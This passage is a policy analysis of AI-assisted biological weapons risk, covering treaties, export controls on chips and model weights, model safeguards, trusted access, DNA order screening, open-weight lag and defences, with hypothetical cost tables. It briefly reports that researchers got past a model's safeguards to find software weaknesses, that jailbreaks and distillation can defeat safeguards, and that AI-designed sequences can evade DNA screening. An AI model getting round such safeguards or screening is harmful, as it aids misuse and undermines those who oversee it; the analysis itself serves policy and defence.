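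Its 20 recommendations cover both general-purpose models and biological AI tools, and focus on harms that could have a global impact. It recommends that governments test the most capable models before release, require companies that make DNA to screen orders and customers, and share information about threats with each other. It is more cautious about open-weight models, recommending that governments consider whether to limit access to the weights of some models trained on sensitive biological data, and warning against suppressing useful innovation.

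The recommendations do not include inspections of state laboratories, so experts from rival countries could endorse a long list of measures without facing the problem that made the 2001 protocol fail. A government can also take most of the measures at home and get some of the benefit even if others do nothing.

### Is an agreement premature?

In September 2025, soon after researchers announced the first AI-designed viruses, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis wrote that calls for international agreements on AI and biological weapons express concern without offering an effective policy. He argued that the Cold War nuclear agreements were possible because leaders remembered the Second World War and had lived through the Cuban Missile Crisis, so both sides feared the same thing. He saw no such shared fear of AI, and thought China and Russia were unwilling to discuss its risks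 seriously.

That last point is now partly out of date, at least for China. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* describes how both governments changed their minds without a catastrophe. Beijing noticed that other countries expected the two leading powers to act, and saw little disadvantage in talking. Senior members of the Trump administration had mocked AI safety, but began to take it more seriously after Anthropic briefed them on Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Hacking was the danger that persuaded Washington, which may be why the summit texts don't mention biology. Before the May summit, though, analysts quoted in The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* listed AI-designed biological weapons among the two presidents' shared concerns.

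Lewis also argues that China might negotiate to slow American progress, just as it used to propose limits on conventional arms that covered American weapons but not its own. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by a former White House official, accepts that rivalry and recommends narrow talks alongside maximum pressure. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that other former officials think talks are worth having even without an agreement, because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. But that gives Chinese officials a reason to say little, similar to the reason rivals refuse inspectors in Coe and Vaynman's account.

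Lewis also argues that each additional participant makes agreement harder, although Russia, Europe and perhaps India will want to take part. The supplier game supports him. With m at $3 billion, a state has to be 57% sure that every other supplier will restrict. If each is independently 90% likely to do so, a state can be 90% sure when there is one other supplier, but only about 59% sure when there are five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Leaving suppliers out of the talks does not solve this, because they can still release the capability. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, takes this as a reason for China and the United States to start with open models. He argues that no state gains from letting these models spread unchecked, and he wants American agencies to be willing to share intelligence on the danger even with China.

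Lewis considers two forms an agreement could take. One is a political promise by China, Russia and the United States not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons. He thought their leaders were unlikely to make one, and it would add little to the BWC, which already bans developing the weapons. The other is a set of technical thresholds, like the limits on range and payload that members of the Missile Technology Control Regime use to decide which missiles to control. Lewis says nobody understands AI well enough to set thresholds that would last. INHR/CNAS' recommendations call for thresholds based on what a model can do, but do not set any. Lewis is probably right that a fixed number would become outdated. A limit set at o3's score on the virology test would by now cover many ordinary models, and governments would have to keep revising it.

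Lewis would rather amend existing non-proliferation agreements than write a new one for AI. But any amendment to the BWC that let members check on each other would face the same objections as the 2001 protocol. Lewis himself says that controls on biological weapons are difficult to design, because the equipment used to make them can also brew beer, and that distant observers make mistakes. His example is the American bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, although American officials suspected it of making chemical weapons, not biological ones.

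He also favours patience because he thinks biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI does not change this. He understates how often people have used them, leaving out Japan's attacks on China and the anthrax letters of 2001. The history of state programmes still supports his view that most governments have found little use for them. That history is less reassuring about apocalyptic groups, which would not mind infecting their own side.

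Most of Lewis's objections apply to a treaty limiting what states do in their own laboratories. They are weaker against an agreement on a short list of biological requests that American and Chinese models should both refuse. The two governments could agree on the list without a UN conference, each could test the other's public models, and companies would lose little business. Both countries' weapons and biodefence scientists could still use whatever their governments gave them. This would make the agreement less effective, but it is also why both governments could accept it, as they accepted Resolution 1540.

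## Can access to AI models be restricted in practice?

If American and Chinese models refused the same dangerous requests, terrorists would look for help elsewhere. They might download an open-weight model, jailbreak a closed one, or use a small biological AI tool that no rule covers. Restriction is worthwhile only if these alternatives are less useful, harder to get, or take longer to become available.

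Governments and companies can intervene at several points, from the sale of a computer chip to the delivery of a piece of DNA.

| Point of control | Who controls it | Whom it mainly hinders | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chip companies and their governments | Rivals training large models | Existing models and small tools |
| Model weights | Developers | Anyone who wants their own copy of a closed model | Open-weight models, use over the internet |
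| Remote access with safeguards | Developers | Beginners | Harmful requests that look honest |
| Trusted access | Developers, sometimes with governments | Biologists nobody has checked | Approved users with bad intentions |
| Biological training data | Laboratories, funders and databases | Developers of new biological AI tools | Data already public |
| Laboratory instruments | Manufacturers and their governments | Rivals' laboratories | Instruments already sold |
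| DNA orders | Companies that make DNA | People who have to buy DNA | Companies that do not screen |

### Chips

Governments can track advanced chips more easily than software because chips are physical goods. The United States has expanded its controls on chips for China since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries, and the rule announced just before the Shenzhen summit is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply a lot of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement starts at roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

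The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, gives the development of weapons of mass destruction as one reason for the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). But the government also has a financial interest in chip exports. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the bureau eased its controls on some advanced chips for China in January 2026, under a policy that gives the US government 25% of the proceeds as a fee. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) adds that exporters have to meet security and testing conditions and that officials decide case by case.

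Chip controls do little against terrorists, who can use an existing model instead of training a large one. Biological AI tools need even less computing power. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes tests of seven open-source protein and genomics models, ranging from 6 million to 40 billion parameters, all on H100 chips. In the earlier formula, chip controls mostly increase A, the advantage over rivals, and barely change the chance of a terrorist attack.

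### Model weights and the rule of January 2025

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the export of AI models' weights (their parameters). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) listed help with chemical or biological weapons among the dangers. The AI Diffusion Rule, as it became known, would have required companies to get a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. It initially covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Companies from the United States and certain allies could have moved weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

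The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open one. Both exemptions made sense, since a licence requirement cannot keep a foreign buyer from something free to download. But they meant the rule would cover fewer closed models each time someone published a better open one.

Companies and allied governments objected, mostly to the rule's worldwide limits on chips. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply in full, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. The bureau called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and a threat to innovation, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The bureau never enforced the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026 along with the export category for model weights.

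Even if enforced, the rule would mainly have kept companies from moving copies of American models to places where someone might steal them or a foreign government might seize them. It would not have stopped foreigners from using the models over the internet.

### Remote access with safeguards

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can also use separate AI systems, called classifiers, to check what users ask. How much the classifiers hinder attackers depends on how many honest users the developer is willing to turn away.

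When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model because its tests had found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly for everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for research.

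A filter this broad should be much harder for beginners to get past than the safeguards that barely slowed the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. But Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to protect any model fully against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests to get past safeguards. Experts can also make harmful work look like ordinary research. Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation and release the copy without safeguards. Anthropic has made distillation harder in Fable 5.1 but has not claimed to have stopped it.

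US export law may already cover some of what an AI model writes. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the law treats unpublished know-how about producing certain pathogens and toxins as controlled technology. Giving it to a foreign citizen counts as an export, even if both people are in the United States. Published information and basic research are exempt, but a model might combine public facts into something new that is not exempt. The developer could then be responsible for an illegal export, which gives it a reason to find out what its model can do.

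Export-control law also makes it harder to test models for biological dangers. Many of the best testers are foreigners, and a licence to share results with them can take a month or more, while companies want to finish testing in weeks. Commerce Department rules often let companies share such information with citizens of Australia Group countries without a licence, but the State Department's stricter rules on military technology do not. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a general permission to run these tests. Bloomfield and colleagues want a narrow exemption for approved testers, which would weaken security little because those testers are trying to prevent misuse.

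### The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The US government has shown that it can cut off foreign users of a closed model within hours. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model. The rule applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

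The order was reportedly prompted by the models' hacking abilities, not their biological ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify weaknesses in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic says it then found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same weaknesses. If so, foreigners could get most of what the order denied them elsewhere, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

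The two sides negotiated a settlement, which Bove (2026) calls "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also raised more false alarms on ordinary coding. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to new models and to report serious misuse quickly.

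Lawyers doubt that the government had the authority to issue the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now. An American legal technology company with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. According to Swift's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, defended the order before Congress in July as a step towards common standards for reviewing advanced models.

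A government could use the same kind of order against a model with dangerous biological abilities, and it would work quickly. But it would also cut off every foreign hospital, and perhaps domestic ones if the developer could not tell users apart. Middle powers that import their AI had reason to fear suddenly losing access, and in June they lost it over a dispute they had no part in.

### Trusted access

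Anthropic worked with the US government to develop a trusted access programme for life scientists. Approved users get Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards that allow professional research. At launch, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit foreign partners.

Scientists without access may lose a lot. Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed to attach to 12 biological targets, a common first step in developing a medicine. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. A foreign laboratory limited to ordinary methods might need to make and test three to five times as many designs for the same number of successes. These losses belong in C for any country whose scientists the supplier shuts out, and they help explain why importers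 want guaranteed access.

Users who pass a check can still misuse a model later. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters would probably have passed, and a state weapons programme could apply through a real university or medical institute. Trusted access is therefore best at stopping people with no scientific position, who are also the most likely to need a model's help.

### Rules in China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

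Governments outside the United States have also named biological misuse in their AI policies. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, lists the risk that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and sets no penalties.

The European Union's AI Act places binding extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, developers agree to assess whether these models could help people make biological weapons, and to reduce the danger. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever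 is higher. Unlike the abandoned American rule, these duties also cover open-weight models above the threshold. But the Act exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so, like Resolution 1540, it does not restrict a state's own weapons scientists.

Britain relies more on testing. Its AI Security Institute works with developers to test leading models for chemical and biological misuse. In October 2024, the British government also published voluntary guidance encouraging companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders.

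### Small biological AI tools

Rules that depend on computing power miss most biological AI tools. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, is one of the largest. It has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each piece of data, which gives:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

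Evo 2's training compute is about a fifth of the European threshold and about 2% of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold. The EU's duties would also not apply to Evo 2 because a model that handles only DNA is not a general-purpose model.

In October 2023, US President Joe Biden ordered developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, one thousandth of the threshold for other models. Evo 2 would have been well above the biology threshold. The order did not restrict access to models, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

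An even lower threshold would catch more tools, but it would also cover many harmless university projects. Computing power is a poor guide to danger in biology, since small specialised tools often outperform large models. Regulators could instead judge tools by what they do or what data went into them, but they would need biologists to assess each one and would still be too late for tools that are already publicly available.

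### Training data and laboratory instruments

Developers can make a biological AI tool less dangerous by leaving some data out of its training. The developers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. This offers less protection when the weights are open, because later users can train the model on more data. Laboratories and public databases could restrict the most sensitive data, but much of it has been public for years, and US export law exempts published information. Restrictions would be more effective for data that scientists have not yet produced.

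This is partly why, in January 2025, the United States began requiring licences to export some laboratory instruments to countries where it fears misuse. The instruments measure many features of cells or proteins at once. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that they quickly produce large datasets, which could be used to train AI for military purposes. Its examples were improving soldiers' performance, connecting brains to machines, developing new materials and "possibly biological weapons".

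Biological weapons were the last and most tentative item on that list, so the rule was probably meant more to preserve an advantage over rivals than to prevent an attack. Terrorists are unlikely to generate huge datasets to train their own model. Rivals can keep using the machines they already have, and may buy others from manufacturers the rule doesn't cover. The machines are also used for research on health, food and energy, so every refused licence hinders civilian work.

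### DNA synthesis orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA as well as advice. Biologists usually order DNA from specialised companies, which can check who the customer is and compare each order with known dangerous sequences. This screening works whichever model the customer used, so it remains useful after a capable open-weight model appears.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States was voluntary until 5 November 2026, when the government announced new rules for scientists with federal funding. They will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check customers and screen orders. The requirements will be phased in over 340 days, by October 2027, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

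The biologists quoted in the summary mostly welcomed the policy but thought it incomplete. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that the standards agency in charge would get enough money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the policy covers only federally funded researchers, but hoped companies would start screening all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only in the United States, leaves out machines already in use, and does not affect methods of altering organisms that don't require synthetic DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend screening to everyone and that the text of a suitable law already exists.

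Even supporters of screening set goals that allow for some gaps. The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

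AI can weaken the screening of DNA orders by designing sequences that do not resemble known dangers. Bloomfield and colleagues report that researchers from three countries found such a weakness and helped to fix it. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another response, a hidden mark that Google DeepMind can put in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. The mark could help DNA companies recognise designs from a responsible developer's tool, but they would still have to screen unmarked orders because other tools may not add it.

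DNA screening also avoids part of the problem that stops rival AI suppliers from jointly restricting access. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening without a treaty if the United States requires it of anyone selling to its market. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are working on their own measures. States with weapons programmes have little reason to object, because their laboratories can make DNA themselves.

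### What a delay is worth

Controls on closed models lose most of their value once an open-weight model can do the same things. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models overall. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

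Neither figure is specific to biology, where the lag could be longer if developers of open models leave dangerous data out of training, or shorter if an open general-purpose model can make up the difference by using open biological AI tools. With a three-month lag, an open-weight model would have matched Fable 5's biological abilities by about September 2026, while a seven-month lag would move that to January 2027.

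In the earlier example, keeping terrorists away from AI avoided $10 billion of expected harm over ten years and cost $4 billion, or $1 billion of harm avoided and $400 million of costs per year. Suppose that these figures apply to a single model and that an open-weight model matches it after three months. The restriction then avoids only $250 million of harm and costs $100 million, for a gain of $150 million. With a lag of seven months, the gain is about $350 million. Both are far below the $6 billion that the state would gain if the restriction worked for the full ten years.

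A lasting lag is worth more because it delays every generation of models. Suppose developers release a new generation each year for ten years, and each adds $1 billion a year to the expected harm once terrorists can use it. If terrorists get every generation three months late, the state avoids $250 million in expected harm per generation, or $2.5 billion in total. With a seven-month lag, it avoids about $5.8 billion.

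Whether this is worth the cost depends on when the supplier lifts its restrictions. Checking users continuously would cost $4 billion over the ten years. But a supplier could stop checking users of a closed model once an open model had caught up, much as the AI Diffusion Rule would have stopped controlling the closed model's weights. With a three-month lag, the supplier would pay for checks during only three months of each year, or $1 billion in total.

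| Lag | Expected harm avoided | Net gain if checks never stop | Net gain if checks stop when open models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Seven months | 5.8 | +1.8 | +3.5 |

*Hypothetical figures for ten yearly generations of models, in billions of dollars.*

If the checks are permanent, the state breaks even only if the lag is at least 4.8 months. The two published estimates fall on either side of that figure, so under these assumptions a government would need to know the lag in biology to tell whether permanent checks were worthwhile. Stopping the checks is also risky, because a closed model may still be easier for a beginner to use than an equally capable open one.

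A delay also prevents only a small part of the expected harm. Without any restriction, the ten generations in this example would cause $55 billion of expected harm, because the first adds to the danger for ten years, the second for nine, and so on. Even the seven-month lag would prevent only about a tenth of that.

The United States cannot set the length of the lag alone. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the leading closed models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models and nobody else released comparable ones, the lag would grow from three months to six. In the example, that would raise the harm avoided from $2.5 billion to $5 billion. China would be safer too, but its companies would lose users, and the Chinese government would have to decide whether the extra three months were worth that loss.

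## Would defences serve states better than restriction?

Restricting an AI model may keep its capabilities from spreading for only a few months, until an open-weight model can do the same things. Some researchers therefore think governments should put more effort into defences, such as disease detection, vaccines, protective equipment and better ways to find out who caused an outbreak. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a general version of this case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), arguing that controlling which AI systems people build and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

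### Toner's case against indefinite non-proliferation

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, applied a similar argument to biological weapons and hacking in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that terrorists would attempt them. But she disagrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about the remedy, because she thinks trying to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely would require ever more invasive controls and still fail.

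Her argument rests on how training costs change. The most advanced models cost more to train each year, so regulators who target only those models have few companies to watch. But once a model reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A model that can help a beginner make a weapon is still dangerous after better models appear, and within a couple of years it may run on a gaming laptop. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

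Toner calls the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can prepare. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, developing treatments that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring, though she says she is no expert in biosecurity. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the newest models closed for a while. Better tests of models' abilities would also lengthen it by giving governments earlier warning.

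Toner disagrees with supporters of restriction less than her title suggests, since many of them want a delay of only a year or two. It is less clear whether the buffer is long enough. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), a RAND report from August 2026 proposes nine layers of defence against AI-assisted attacks, the hardest of which would take more than four years to build. Raschka estimates that open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short to prevent enormous damage.

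A government therefore has to start building defences well before a dangerous model appears. It also gains most from delaying terrorists' access while those defences are unfinished. Suppose an AI capability adds $1 billion a year to a country's expected harm, and finished defences would halve the harm from any attack. Keeping the capability from terrorists for another month prevents about $83 million in expected harm before the defences are ready, but only about $42 million afterwards.

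### Deterrence by resilience

The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, published in August 2026, sets out a detailed plan for the United States. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, Joe Biden's former homeland security adviser, led the work. Governments traditionally deter attacks by threatening punishment or by convincing enemies that an attack would fail. The Belfer Center considers both increasingly insufficient as biological capabilities spread. It wants to combine prevention, detection, attribution and a fast medical response, so that adversaries doubt an attack would succeed, spread or bring any strategic advantage.

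| Part of the plan | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Prevention | Test advanced AI models before release, require DNA screening, control access to sensitive biological data |
| Detection | Monitor wastewater and genetic material nationwide, with a trust fund to pay for it |
| Attribution | Build a permanent national capability, including a library of the traces that genetic engineering leaves |
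| Readiness and response | Keep manufacturing and computing capacity in reserve, speed up clinical trials, prepare protective equipment and prototype vaccines |
| Resilience | Create a national research institute, make more medicines at home, discuss the spread of AI-enabled biotechnology with China |

In Goldsmith's *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, an interview about the plan, Sherwood-Randall says its parts have to work together to change an adversary's calculations. Restriction is one of those parts, so the plan is not an alternative to restriction.

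The plan's executive summary gives no overall cost. The Institute for Progress proposes spending up to $100 million a year for two to three years on one component, a federal system that would sequence the genetic material in samples and use AI to look for pathogens. In the earlier examples, a country faced a 3% chance of a biological attack and a 20% chance of a natural epidemic over ten years, each costing $1 trillion, so its expected loss was $230 billion. A $300 million detection system would cover its construction cost if it reduced that loss by about 0.13%, although the country would also have to pay to run the system and act on its warnings.

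Natural epidemics account for $200 billion of the $230 billion, so the country would have good reason to build the system even if AI did not increase the danger of attack. Restricting AI would not help against natural epidemics. Many defences also depend less on agreement between rivals than restriction does, but ScholarPeer reports that several of RAND's nine measures would be weaker if the United States acted alone.

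### Defences may come late, miss poor countries or fail

Defenders have to work harder than attackers. Participants at a workshop summarised in *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) noted that pathogens copy themselves, while health workers have to treat people one at a time. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of RAND research, identifies only one current advantage for defenders, their better access to tools and knowledge, and warns that cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode it. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) adds that AI tools may improve much faster than anyone can build the physical infrastructure for defence.

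Politics can delay defences further. The workshop participants thought the United States had the science to respond quickly to an outbreak but lacked the will to maintain the institutions needed to do so. Funding rises after an epidemic and falls as people forget. Recent cuts have closed the White House office that coordinated biosecurity. Sherwood-Randall's plan requires new laws and strong presidential leadership, which she says the country has not yet seen on this issue.

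A warning system is also of little use if nobody knows how to respond. The Center for Health Security (2026) says genetic monitoring may fail because officials have no plan for the data and do nothing, or because false alarms waste money and destroy public trust. According to Buchanan and colleagues, earlier American monitoring efforts often failed because decision-makers did not know how to use the results or who should act on them.

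Rich countries would probably get the best protection first, because they can pay for laboratories, stockpiles and factories in advance. Genetic Literacy Project's *The threat of biological conflict is rising. Are we prepared?* (2024) reports that three researchers, Brent, McKelvey and Matheny, have called for the ability to vaccinate all eight billion people within 100 days of an outbreak. That would require an average of 80 million vaccinations a day, even if a vaccine were ready on the first day and one dose were enough. Sherwood-Randall says the United States has a "naked self-interest" in helping other countries, since an outbreak abroad can soon reach it. But governments may be less willing to help during a shortage, when each wants the first doses for its own people.

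A new pathogen could also defeat defences that governments designed for known ones. Sherwood-Randall says that American monitoring mostly looks for pathogens on a list. Sequencing everything in a sample could reveal an unfamiliar pathogen, and masks or clean air could protect people before a vaccine existed. For this reason, RAND has studied physical protection in three catastrophic outbreaks. Kaelber, who researches both AI-assisted bioengineering and natural epidemics, thinks that current AI tools can modify viruses but cannot invent entirely new ones. If he is right, being able to stop pandemics of known viruses would protect against much of the near-term danger.

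Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the critic of claims about AI and de-skilling, argues in the collection introduced by Paxton and Yassif that defences are too weak to deter anyone. She adds that a government that pretends to be ready may encourage states and terrorists to seek biological weapons. She would rather persuade them that these weapons are difficult to make and not worth pursuing. Her approach conflicts with Sherwood-Randall's public warning that people can now do such work with "a laptop and an AI account". That warning might win support for defences, but it could also make the weapons seem easier to obtain than they are.

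### When protection makes an attack more attractive

Defences also change what a state can gain from an attack of its own. A simple way to express this is:

value of an attack = G − K − rR

G is the attacker's gain, K is the blowback on its own people, r is the chance that others identify the attacker, and R is the cost of their retaliation. Suppose a contagious weapon would give a state a military advantage worth $50 billion and cause $40 billion in blowback. If there is a 30% chance that the victim will identify the attacker and impose $100 billion in costs, the attack has an expected value of −$20 billion.

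| Who has defences | G | K | rR | Value of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 40 | 30 | −20 |
| The attacker only | 50 | 10 | 30 | +10 |
| Everyone | 10 | 10 | 30 | −30 |
| The attacker only, with better attribution (r = 60%) | 50 | 10 | 60 | −20 |

*Hypothetical figures, in billions of dollars.*

Defences that everyone shares make an attack less attractive, because the victim suffers less and the attacker gains less. But if only the attacker has defences, it avoids much of the blowback that makes contagious weapons unattractive. Sherwood-Randall worries about this case. In one of her scenarios, an adversary secretly immunises its own people before a war, then releases a disease in the United States to stop American forces from deploying. Such a large vaccination campaign would be difficult to keep secret, and the disease might change enough to escape the vaccine. Still, Curran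 and Eyal's argument that pandemic weapons are useless would apply less to a state that believed it could protect itself.

A well-protected state also loses less when others acquire biological weapons. It can intervene against them with less fear of an attack on its troops or cities, so it keeps more of the influence that Kroenig thinks strong states lose through proliferation. The US military wants this kind of protection, and DVIDS's *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* describes the goal as ensuring that nobody can subject the United States to biological blackmail.

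Good defences can therefore reduce a state's interest in restriction. In the earlier example, keeping terrorists away from AI cut the chance of a $1 trillion attack by one percentage point, at a cost of $4 billion. If defences reduce the harm by 80%, to $200 billion, the restriction avoids only $2 billion of expected harm and is no longer worthwhile. The state stops gaining from restriction once its defences prevent 60% of the harm. Rich supplier states could reach that point first, while poorer countries would still depend on the suppliers' restrictions for protection.

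Sharing defences would make this less likely and would also reassure rivals. A government that develops vaccines openly and offers them abroad looks less like one preparing an attack. Without shared protection, an accident could start an arms race. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, and states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The researchers wrote the race into the scenario, so the exercises do not show that one would happen. But if vaccines quickly contained the pandemic, governments would have less reason to want such a weapon.

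### Removing the attacker's cover

Wide access to AI gives a covert state programme more suspects to hide among, but better attribution can counteract this. In the earlier example, the evidence was four times as likely to appear if the state was guilty, and going from two suspects to 20 cut the probability of its guilt from 80% to 17%. If better forensic tools raised that factor from four to 100, the probability would be 99% with two suspects and 84% with 20 (100/(100 + 19)).

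That would make the cover less valuable (D in the earlier formula), so a government with a weapons programme would have less reason to oppose limits on terrorists' access to AI.

The tools for detecting and tracing engineered weapons are unfinished. The Belfer Center wants to turn an existing US research programme on detecting genetic engineering into a permanent service, with a library of samples or data from laboratories known to handle dangerous pathogens. A secret laboratory would not contribute to it. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, however, argues that engineered weapons would be nearly impossible to detect or trace. Even strong technical evidence may not persuade other countries if the accused state denies it and the accuser keeps some of its intelligence secret.

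Attribution also deters only if punishment follows. If the $100 billion cost of retaliation in the table fell to $20 billion, an attacker with its own defences would gain $28 billion even with a 60% chance of being caught. Amanda Moodie Muldowney, in the Paxton collection, notes that a proportionate punishment is hard to choose and that victims may be reluctant to admit an attack. The mild responses to past poisonings suggest this problem is real.

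Terrorists are harder to deter in this way. Buchanan and colleagues report that political groups usually want the public to know who attacked, which is one reason biological weapons suit them badly, while apocalyptic groups may not care about punishment. According to ScholarPeer, RAND's analysts also recommend blocking attackers with few resources and deterring states. Restriction and attribution therefore complement each other, because restriction works best against attackers with few resources and attribution works best against states.

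### Giving defenders access first

Restriction helps defence most when it denies attackers models that vaccine researchers can still use. Participants at the Livermore workshop hoped AI could speed up detection, attribution and treatment faster than it helped attackers. Toner thinks the newest models can help counter threats from older ones, but only to some extent, because a vaccine designed in an afternoon still has to be tested, manufactured and delivered.

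Restriction gives states time to build defences, but that time is wasted if the people building them are shut out too. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says that biodefence needs secure access to the best AI systems, good biological data and people trained in both fields. It also calls for the government to tell AI developers about biological threats, because they need that information to build useful safeguards. A developer that sends all virology questions to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, makes biodefence harder unless it gives biologists another way to use the stronger model.

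Kaelber doubts that stronger safeguards on general-purpose models would do much to prevent biological threats, because the most important tools for biological design are specialised. He also expects those tools to deliver cures before they cause harm, so states would give up more by restricting them. Steph Guerra, who led the RAND report, told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that governments should fund large projects to collect the biological data that medicine needs, but let only legitimate scientists use the datasets with the greatest potential for misuse.

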